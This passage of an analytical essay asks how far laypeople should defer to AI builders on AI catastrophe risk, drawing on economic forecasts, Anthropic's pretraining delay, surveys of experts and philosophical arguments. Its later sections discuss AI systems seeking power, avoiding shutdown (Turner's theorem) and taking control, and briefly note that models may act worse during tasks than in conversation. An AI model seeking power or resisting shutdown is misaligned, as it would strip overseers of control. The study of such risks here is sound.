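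3. *Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.* The scenario averages are 6% and 2%, a gap of 4 points. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability of p contributes p(1 − p) × 4². For both Ana and Ben, this is 0.75 × 0.25 × 16 = 3.
4. *Disagreement about which scenario will happen.* Each gives a probability 25 points away from their average of 50%. This contributes 0.25² × 4² = 1.

The total is 9.5. The next table compares their shares with those for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

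| Part of the variance | Ana and Ben | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 42.1% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 31.6% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 10.5% | 0.3% |

The economists' disagreement about effects was roughly fifty times as large as their disagreement about which scenario would happen. The pattern was similar for growth in 2050 (19.4% against 0.3%) and stronger for the share of adults working or looking for work that year (39.7% against 0.2%). Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham had the relative sizes of the two disagreements reversed.

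About 84% of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, either about which AI scenario will happen or about its economic effects, rather than from disagreement between economists. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) repeats a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, but nearly all of that 5.2% is each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen. A layperson who defers to an economist here will therefore mostly be adopting her doubts.

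### Why the choice of scenario mattered so little

Economists disagree about the chance of rapid AI progress, despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them put it at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on the growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to change growth only slightly. Step 4 squares the gap between the scenarios, so when the gap is small, even a large disagreement about probabilities barely affects the result.

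The published shares imply a gap of about one percentage point. If the gap had been ten points and nothing else had changed, disagreement about which scenario will happen would have been about twice as large as disagreement about effects. Cunningham's claim could therefore be true among people who all expect very capable AI to transform the economy. But most of the economists surveyed don't expect that, and their reasons are economic. The survey is therefore evidence against his claim as a description of experts in general.

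A separate comparison supports this. Economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. They gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice that of the main sample, but their growth forecasts were almost the same as the main sample's.

The survey's design may still exaggerate the result. Each scenario bundles several abilities, so two people who both assume rapid progress might imagine different combinations of software and robotics ability. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then reflect different assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

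The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. Economists were deeply divided on how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Roughly estimated from these figures, the merger accounts for about 1% of total variance, far too little to explain the 16.1%.

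Low participation is a bigger worry. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys, and only two economists in the final sample were among the famous ones they had sought. People in the industry who expect the most extreme progress may not have taken part. The pooled growth distributions stop at 10% to keep outliers from dominating the variance, but this hides some of the disagreement about explosive growth. The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which may have drawn answers toward past growth rates.

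Judging by METR's 27-hour time horizon, AI had also already passed the slow scenario's programming benchmark by November 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Economists answering today would probably give that scenario less weight, but the comparison with the other panel suggests this would not change their growth forecasts much.

### Adoption lags and Acemoglu's arithmetic

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that companies adopt new technology slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030. That forecast may be too cautious, because factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while an AI agent can often use the software a company already has. But the company still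 has to reorganize its work, and regulators and customers may object.

Acemoglu's estimate shows how far slow adoption can shrink the effect of a capable technology. He assumed that 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Only 4.6% of all tasks are then affected. Automating a task saves 27% of its labor cost, and his total implies that labor makes up about 57% of all costs:

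0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years

Some of these inputs depend on how good AI gets. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with numbers from their own reading of the evidence, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much. That part of the spread fits Cunningham's account fairly well.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain this way. Suppose a layperson takes much higher figures from builders: 60% of tasks exposed, 80% of those profitable to automate, and savings of 50%. Acemoglu's formula then gives about 14% over ten years, or 1.3% a year. That would be a historic boom, but it is far below 30% a year. The formula adds up the savings on existing tasks and is accurate only for fairly small changes, so getting explosive growth requires changing the formula.

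Recent advances in AI have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists in signing a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. His increased worry shows that advances in capability can change an economist's mind, but it is not a growth forecast.

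### When AI can replace workers

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on the GATE model, start from a different mechanism. Companies can build more machines whenever it is profitable, but they can't build more people, so a labor shortage eventually limits growth. If AI could substitute for people in nearly all work, companies could add labor by building more AI systems.

Suppose an AI worker costs $100,000 to build and earns $100,000 a year after running costs, and its owner reinvests 30% of the earnings in more AI workers. Ignoring wear and tear, the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year. If each costs $500,000 to build, the number grows by only 6% a year. Growth could speed up if AI workers also did research, including on AI itself. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI becomes able to replace human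 labor broadly. Their reasons for doubt include regulation and physical limits.

The people who built these models don't treat their output as a prediction. Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model could be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles to the model, such as nervous investors and workers who are slow to change jobs, reduced growth less than the team had expected. Epoch AI still argues for only moderate confidence because it finds near-certainty in either direction hard to justify.

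The skeptics' main answer is that some work will remain scarce. A drug company with a million AI chemists may still have to wait for clinical trials. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. In a simple model where AI does a share s of all work for free and people move to the rest, the most that output can rise is:

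maximum increase in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Suppose AI does half of all work (s = 0.5) and has the same abilities in each of the following cases. If different kinds of work can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), output can at most double. The limit is a quadrupling if σ is 0.5 and about a thousandfold increase if σ is 0.9. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. A builder learns a good deal about s from her work but almost nothing about σ, so knowing AI's abilities is not enough to determine its economic effects. Economists at least study how spending and employment responded to past automation, although they have never seen a technology that could do half of all work.

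### Economists and AI experts on 2050

The economists and AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey hold similar views about how fast AI will progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, and AI experts 62%. But when both groups assumed rapid progress by 2030, the median economist forecast annual economic growth of 3.5% around 2050, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. The economy would double in about 20 years at the first rate and in a little over 13 at the second.

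Economists know more than AI researchers about how earlier technologies spread, and many of them pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some participants who forecast high growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle. AI researchers may have a better sense than economists of how likely such breakthroughs are, but a weaker sense of how long they take to reach factories and hospitals.

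Neither group has had feedback on forecasts like these, and Kahneman and Klein list such feedback among the conditions for trusting professional judgment. The groups' forecast ranges also overlap heavily. The typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth would fall between 1% and 7%, and the typical AI expert gave the same chance to a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. The AI experts disagreed with one another more than the economists did, so someone who wanted to defer to them would still have to choose which ones. Differences over effects made up 31% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts of 2050 growth, compared with 19% for economists.

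### What builders know about adoption

It would be a mistake to conclude that builders have no purchase on the economic question. Consider a company deciding whether to give a task to AI. Write c for the cost of running the AI, f for how often it fails, D for the damage from a failure and w for the cost of having a person do the task reliably. The company saves money when:

c + f × D < w

Suppose a person costs $10 per task, the AI costs $1, and each failure costs $60. If the AI fails 20% of the time, its expected cost is $13 per task and the company keeps the person. If it fails 5% of the time, the expected cost is $4 and the company switches. A builder who knows that her next model will be much more reliable can foresee that switch before economists see it in the data. She knows the AI's cost and failure rate, but the cost of a failure and the cost of a person depend on the customer's business.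 Whether automation saves money is therefore a mixed question, and Acemoglu's 23% is a guess at the answer for the whole economy.

Builders can also see how people use their systems. Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, which has usage records that outside economists could only guess at. Tasks for which people make significant use of Claude account for about 14% of all work time, with use that only assists a worker counted at half weight. About half of use on Claude's website looks like automation, in which the user hands over the whole task. That share rises to about three-quarters where other companies connect Claude to their own software.

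Records of actual use can correct theories about AI's reach. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared five measures of which jobs are exposed to AI. The two based on usage records, one from Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot, give systematically lower figures than those based on what AI could do in theory. The five measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call threatened, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer.

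But builders' records can mislead. An estimate from conversations with Claude implied that people did tasks about five times as fast with AI. Field trials and studies of leading firms suggest a gain of only 35% to 57%, and Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from those figures. Conversations don't show how long people spent checking the answers, which may explain part of the gap. They also show nothing about companies that don't use AI. In late 2025, only 18% of American firms used it, though those firms employed 32% of workers.

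Korinek and colleagues' model separates how much work AI can do from how much people use it for that work, so different people can estimate each number. In its most extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over 50% of all work by 2030 and people use it for 60% of that, so AI plays a part in 30% of work and growth reaches 15.4% a year. In a middle scenario, the figures are 30% and 40%, so AI plays a part in 12% of work and growth is 5.4%. The most modest scenario assumes 20% use, and growth is 2.4%. If AI had the ability assumed in the extreme scenario but people used it only as much as in the modest one, it would play a part in 10% of work, less than in the middle scenario, even though it could do far more.

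A layperson could reasonably take the first of those numbers from builders. Builders' sales and usage data are useful for estimating the second a year or two ahead, since builders see what customers are trying and where they give up. Further ahead, use depends more on laws, training and how whole industries reorganize, which economists who have studied earlier technologies are better placed to judge.

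### Growth is not safety

None of these forecasts includes a probability of catastrophe. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model. The survey participants could take them into account, and some economists mentioned existential risk and social collapse as reasons why growth might be lower under rapid progress. A participant might therefore forecast low growth either because they expect AI to change little or because they fear it could be catastrophic.

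The survey's main figures would also hide such a fear, because respondents gave median forecasts. A person who sees a 5% chance of human extinction can give almost the same median as a person who sees none. Karger and colleagues didn't ask whether AI is safe, so the economists' 3.5% isn't evidence that it is.

Forecasts of adoption are more relevant to Carlsmith's argument than forecasts of growth. Large savings would strengthen companies' incentives to deploy AI, and slow adoption would give people more time to discover AI's flaws before they depend on it. But an economy-wide average can miss the uses that matter most, because AI could play a part in only 10% of work and still run a country's power grid or advise its generals.

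## Strategic and philosophical subquestions

Carlsmith's argument requires that people deploy a dangerous AI system, fail to correct it in time and then lose control to it. Whether they would do so is a strategic question that depends on how firms, governments and AI systems respond to one another. The argument also depends on philosophical questions, such as how bad a loss of human power would be. Builders have special knowledge of the strategic questions, but they also have large conflicts of interest.

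| Strategic question | Useful evidence | Who has it | What builders can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would firms or states deploy an unsafe system? | Earlier races for dangerous technology | Historians, security scholars, regulators | Their own firm's plans and pressures |
| Would warnings bring correction? | Accident investigations and what changed afterwards | Investigators, regulators, historians of technology | How their managers treat bad news |
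| Could a misaligned system overpower people? | Cyberattacks, military exercises, the state of defenses | Security scholars, armed forces | What the system can do and how fast they could stop it |

### Whether anyone would deploy an unsafe system

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some people would ignore even mounting evidence of danger, as some do with climate change. Competition could also leave too little time for safety work, and a system might seem safe until after its release.

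They also discuss the objection that a catastrophe would be bad for business, so even a company that cares only about profit would invest in safety. That seems right for harms a company can foresee and would have to pay for, but competition weakens it. Suppose a company thinks its new system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If it holds the system back, there is a 90% chance a rival will release an equally risky one. Holding back then lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, and the company loses its customers.

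History has examples of both recklessness and restraint. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, yet most stayed on after Germany surrendered. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Training AI models does not teach people why those cases went differently.

### What builders see from inside

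Builders can say how strong the competitive pressure is now because they work under it, though an economist could have predicted that it would exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

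Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and isn't a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He thinks a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Few outsiders could know this, but the rivals' own staff would know better than he does whether their companies became any safer.

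In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei says the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

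The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because one company may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes. The delay was meant to make the next model safer, but neither figure measures how much safer it will be.

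Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that continuing this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months. Using the same model as Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model they already have. They contrast this with the "extra year or two" that Amodei discussed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

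### How much to discount for interests

Anthropic sold shares to the public eleven days before the November essay appeared. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the risks Anthropic listed for investors included "existential risk to humanity". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing is only weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

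The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's charges: that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

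The charge about pausing matters most for deference. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, and he may well mean it. But an employee who truthfully described the company's pause commitments in 2025 would have misled outsiders about its policy in 2026. Inside knowledge of a company's plans goes out of date when the pressure on the company changes, and a forecast of catastrophe has to cover moments of extreme pressure.

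The critics' statement is not strong evidence about risk either. It has more than 1,000 signatories, from safety researchers to people who want to speed up AI, but we can't tell from a signature which claims a person has checked. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin of River AI, run other AI companies.

One way to allow for people's interests is to ask how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Anthropic's leaders would say they can build AI safely if that is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to 54% after hearing them say it. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that employees would complain of pressure not to slow down if the pressure is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Hearing their complaint should raise the listener's belief that the pressure is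 real from 50% to 86%. Perhaps the complaint should count for a little less, since rules that slow every company would protect the ones already ahead.

Selection also affects builders' views, and discounting for their interests doesn't correct for it. Amodei recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". People who decided the danger was too great mostly don't work at AI companies, so builders may be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders, even though some alignment researchers took their jobs because they were worried.

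Some of Amodei's claims don't rest on inside knowledge. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. Running an AI company gives Amodei little special evidence about how the Chinese government would respond. Diplomats and scholars of China would be better sources on that question.

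### Whether warnings would bring correction

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost after managers overruled a sound warning. Cold weather could make the O-rings, the elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, fail. Six months before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier, Thiokol, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but gave way when NASA officials objected. *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

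Boisjoly had helped design the system he warned about, and NASA had procedures for hearing him. Price points out that AI researchers are warning about systems that don't exist yet, and that in 2023 no institution had the authority to assess their warnings. Governments have since begun to fill that gap. Amodei, for example, welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

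After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two years and redesigned the joint. Other industries learn the same way, which is a large part of why flying is so safe. With AI, the hope is that accidents bad enough to force changes will come before one too bad to recover from. Accident investigators and regulators know how bad an accident usually has to be to force changes. Builders know whether their own managers listen, though they have reasons not to discuss it in public.

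### Whether people could resist

Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could gain enough power to overcome resistance. They could be far more capable than people, for example at developing weapons. There could be a great many of them, since software is easy to copy. Or people could voluntarily hand them power, as armies might by letting them control drones. Builders know a lot about capabilities and the number of copies, but military planners know more about the drones.

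Resistance also depends on how well people learn from earlier attempts. Suppose AI systems make 100 attempts to take power, each with a 1% chance of success. If people learn nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If people improve their defenses after every failed attempt, halving the next one's chance of success, that chance falls to about 2%. A builder might estimate the initial 1% by testing how often her company's safeguards stop a misbehaving model. Whether the chance then halves after each failure depends on whether governments and rival companies act on the warning, and on whether the AI systems learn from failure too.

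### Whether most goals reward power

All this assumes that AI systems will seek power. The usual reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an AI reason to seek the same things. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help an AI whether its goal was to prove theorems or to cure cancer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strongest of three claims:

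1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Even the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

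The third claim holds only if an AI's goals are badly wrong, not just imperfect. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI might give too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that getting enough of it would outweigh that harm. For example, an AI that counts human disempowerment as −1,000 and each new theorem as +1 would accept disempowerment for 1,001 theorems.

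Thorstad doubts that training will produce such goals in systems that understand what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers well in conversation may still act badly during a task, as Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos 5 suggest.

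Other researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. The result that Thorstad examines, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), defines the power of a situation s by how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over possible goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward for acting perfectly from s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, situations with more options give an agent at least as much power as situations with fewer. Being shut down leaves only one option, so avoiding it is better for most goals.

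As a simplified case, suppose an agent can choose among 100 final states, one of which is shutdown, and values each differently. If we shuffle the values among the states at random, shutdown gets the highest value only 1% of the time. In that sense, 99% of goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from subjugating humanity, and that power in Turner's sense would be just as useful for saving the whales. He also reverses the result by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of, say, 900 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The same counting then implies that about 90% of goals favor Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that all those states are much like being shut down, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

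Thorstad's most important objection is that an AI doesn't get its goals by a random shuffle. For example, he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument about bad goals for much the same reason.

These objections show that the theorem doesn't prove catastrophe, but they don't show that AI systems won't seek power. Bales and colleagues observe that this depends on whether power would help future systems achieve the goals they actually have. People might also deliberately give an AI the goal of gaining power. The question therefore shifts from all possible agents to what training produces and what people ask for, and builders know more than philosophers about what training produces.

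### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and is unwilling to defer to others about it. Thorstad lists several ways to deny this, at least for a future without people. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people who would not otherwise exist doesn't make the world better. Others argue that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous.

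Humanity could also survive without power, and Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales arguing that some forms of disempowerment fall well short of catastrophe. For example, people might keep their homes, families and local elections but no longer decide how the world uses its resources. Some would consider that a tragedy, while others would be content with it.

Two people could agree on every fact about such a future, yet one could give this premise 95% and the other 50%. Replacing 95% with 50% would cut Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 2.7%, and the drop would reflect doubt about values rather than a change in what anyone expects to happen.

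### How much risk to accept

After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right.

How likely a shuttle is to fail and whether to fly it at that risk are different questions. An astronaut might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death to go to space, and a government might refuse to let her. Knowing how O-rings behave in the cold doesn't settle which of them is right. NASA's managers had the authority to decide what risk to take, but they had no good reason to reject the engineers' view of how large it was. Similarly, a layperson can accept a builder's estimate of how often a safeguard fails but reject the builder's opinion that this rate is safe enough.

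Price's principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. In its simplest form, a precaution is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of disaster, L is the loss, and C is the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. If the loss is a million times the cost, any risk above one in a million justifies the precaution.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Among 8 billion people, a one-in-10-million risk of extinction means 800 expected deaths, compared with 400 million at a 5% risk.

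The comparison is rough because the aviation figure is per flight, and the AI figure could apply to each model, each year or the whole century. It also leaves out the benefits. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delaying AI would also lead to deaths, and weighing those deaths against a small risk to everyone is a matter of values.

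If L is large enough, Price's rule seems to forbid almost any action, however unlikely the disaster. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer, but it relies on expert estimates that may be unreliable.

Price and Thorstad disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the unprecedented political concern about AI risk needs a correspondingly strong argument. Price puts the burden on people who want to dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Price's view seems better for deciding whether to investigate a danger, since investigating takes few resources. Thorstad's has more force when a precaution is expensive or takes money away from problems such as poverty.

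### What 272 experts disagreed about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, compared with about 12% if "pragmatic" precautions were taken. The survey counted $100 billion in losses or a million deaths as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

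The experts' typical severity scores were close together, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues found especially large disagreements about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

The experts agreed most about who is most and least responsible. For example, they agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are primarily responsible for most of the risks. They agreed less about who is moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues call the disagreement over responsibility "largely normative", meaning that it is about values and more data would not settle it. For instance, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for its customers' AI depends partly on how much blame distant causes deserve.

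The survey didn't test that interpretation. It defined responsibility as a mixture of who should act, who is able to act and whose actions contribute to the harm, and experts gave one rating covering all three. Only the first is clearly about values. Two experts might rate a computing company differently because they disagree about whether it could detect a dangerous customer, and builders could help settle that disagreement.

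The experts also judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks. Unlike astronauts, who choose to fly, most people exposed to AI risk had no say in it, so a risk that builders would accept for themselves may still be wrong to impose on others.

### Whether to defer to philosophers

Philosophers are something like Hall's analyst-experts because they know the arguments about such questions and have practice at finding flaws in them. Someone who has never considered whether it is good to create happy people will probably make mistakes that philosophers identified decades ago.

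But readers can often check good philosophical work themselves instead of deferring to experts. Anyone who reads Thorstad's three claims can see that the third doesn't follow from the first, whereas a layperson can't check a builder's report of an unpublished training run. Deference is more useful for the mathematics of Turner's theorem, which most readers can't check either.

On values, philosophers get none of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, and they disagree with one another. A layperson choosing one to defer to would probably go by the values she already had. Even a group of philosophers who agree may be speaking partly outside their field. Price signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. Their work bears on whether a company may risk everyone's future for the greater good, but not on whether Anthropic lobbied for self-serving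 regulation.

A layperson can therefore learn from philosophers which positions exist and what each implies, and then judge the values herself. She can also give separate answers for different values. Using Carlsmith's estimates for the other subquestions, she would put the risk at 5.4% if disempowerment would be a catastrophe and at zero if it wouldn't.

People can't each decide for themselves what risks a company may impose on everyone, because they will judge differently and the same rule has to cover them all. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest. A government would still need builders to help it estimate the risk and would have to check what they told it.

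## How much of the disagreement the technical subquestions explain

Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. If they differ mainly about the technology, builders could bring their estimates close together by answering the technical subquestions. But if they differ mainly about how governments would respond or what counts as a catastrophe, they could accept all the builders' answers and still disagree almost as much. We can test this by replacing one person's technical answers with the other's and seeing how much of the gap remains.

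### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment collected the numbers needed to do this for Carlsmith's argument. It asked superforecasters to review his report and give their own probability for each premise. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

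| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 1.23 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |

The superforecasters' answers to the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They were more worried than he was that people would build dangerous AI, but far less worried about what would happen next. If they had adopted his first three answers, their overall estimate would have halved, moving it further from his.

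Alignment difficulty and damage are both partly technical questions, so the argument does not divide into a technical first half and a non-technical second half. If builders proved Carlsmith right about both questions and the superforecasters accepted his answers, the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise only from 0.21% to 0.37%. If they instead accepted his answers on disempowerment and catastrophe, it would rise to 4%, close to his 5%. Most of this disagreement is therefore about strategy and values.

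Some of the disagreement about disempowerment may still be technical. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. A superforecaster who imagines a system that barely does this will expect people to contain it, while Carlsmith may be imagining a much stronger one. In that case, part of the eightfold difference between their estimates reflects a disagreement about how capable AI will be by 2070. The superforecasters' other answers fit this explanation, since they gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but artificial general intelligence only 40%.

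When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability that all six premises are true, their figure was 1%, five times the 0.2% that their medians imply. Both figures are well below Carlsmith's, but the size of the disagreement depends on which one we use.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their bare numbers on long-run questions, where their record is less proven. He was "additionally disinclined to defer" on the last premise because he considers it largely a matter of ethics. Someone who agreed with him about that premise but deferred to the superforecasters on the other five would get a risk of 0.5%.

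### Eight weeks of argument

Good Judgment's exercise compared a group with one person. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together two groups for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, so not all of them were builders. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

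Participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Human disempowerment alone did not count, so participants didn't have to judge how bad it would be. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate caused little of even that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI that spring as the reason. Each side could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other side put them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either. Such results are common in this format. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted,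 24% that they had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

The two groups agreed that very capable AI is likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Proof from a builder that such AI was coming would therefore have barely reduced their disagreement about the risk.

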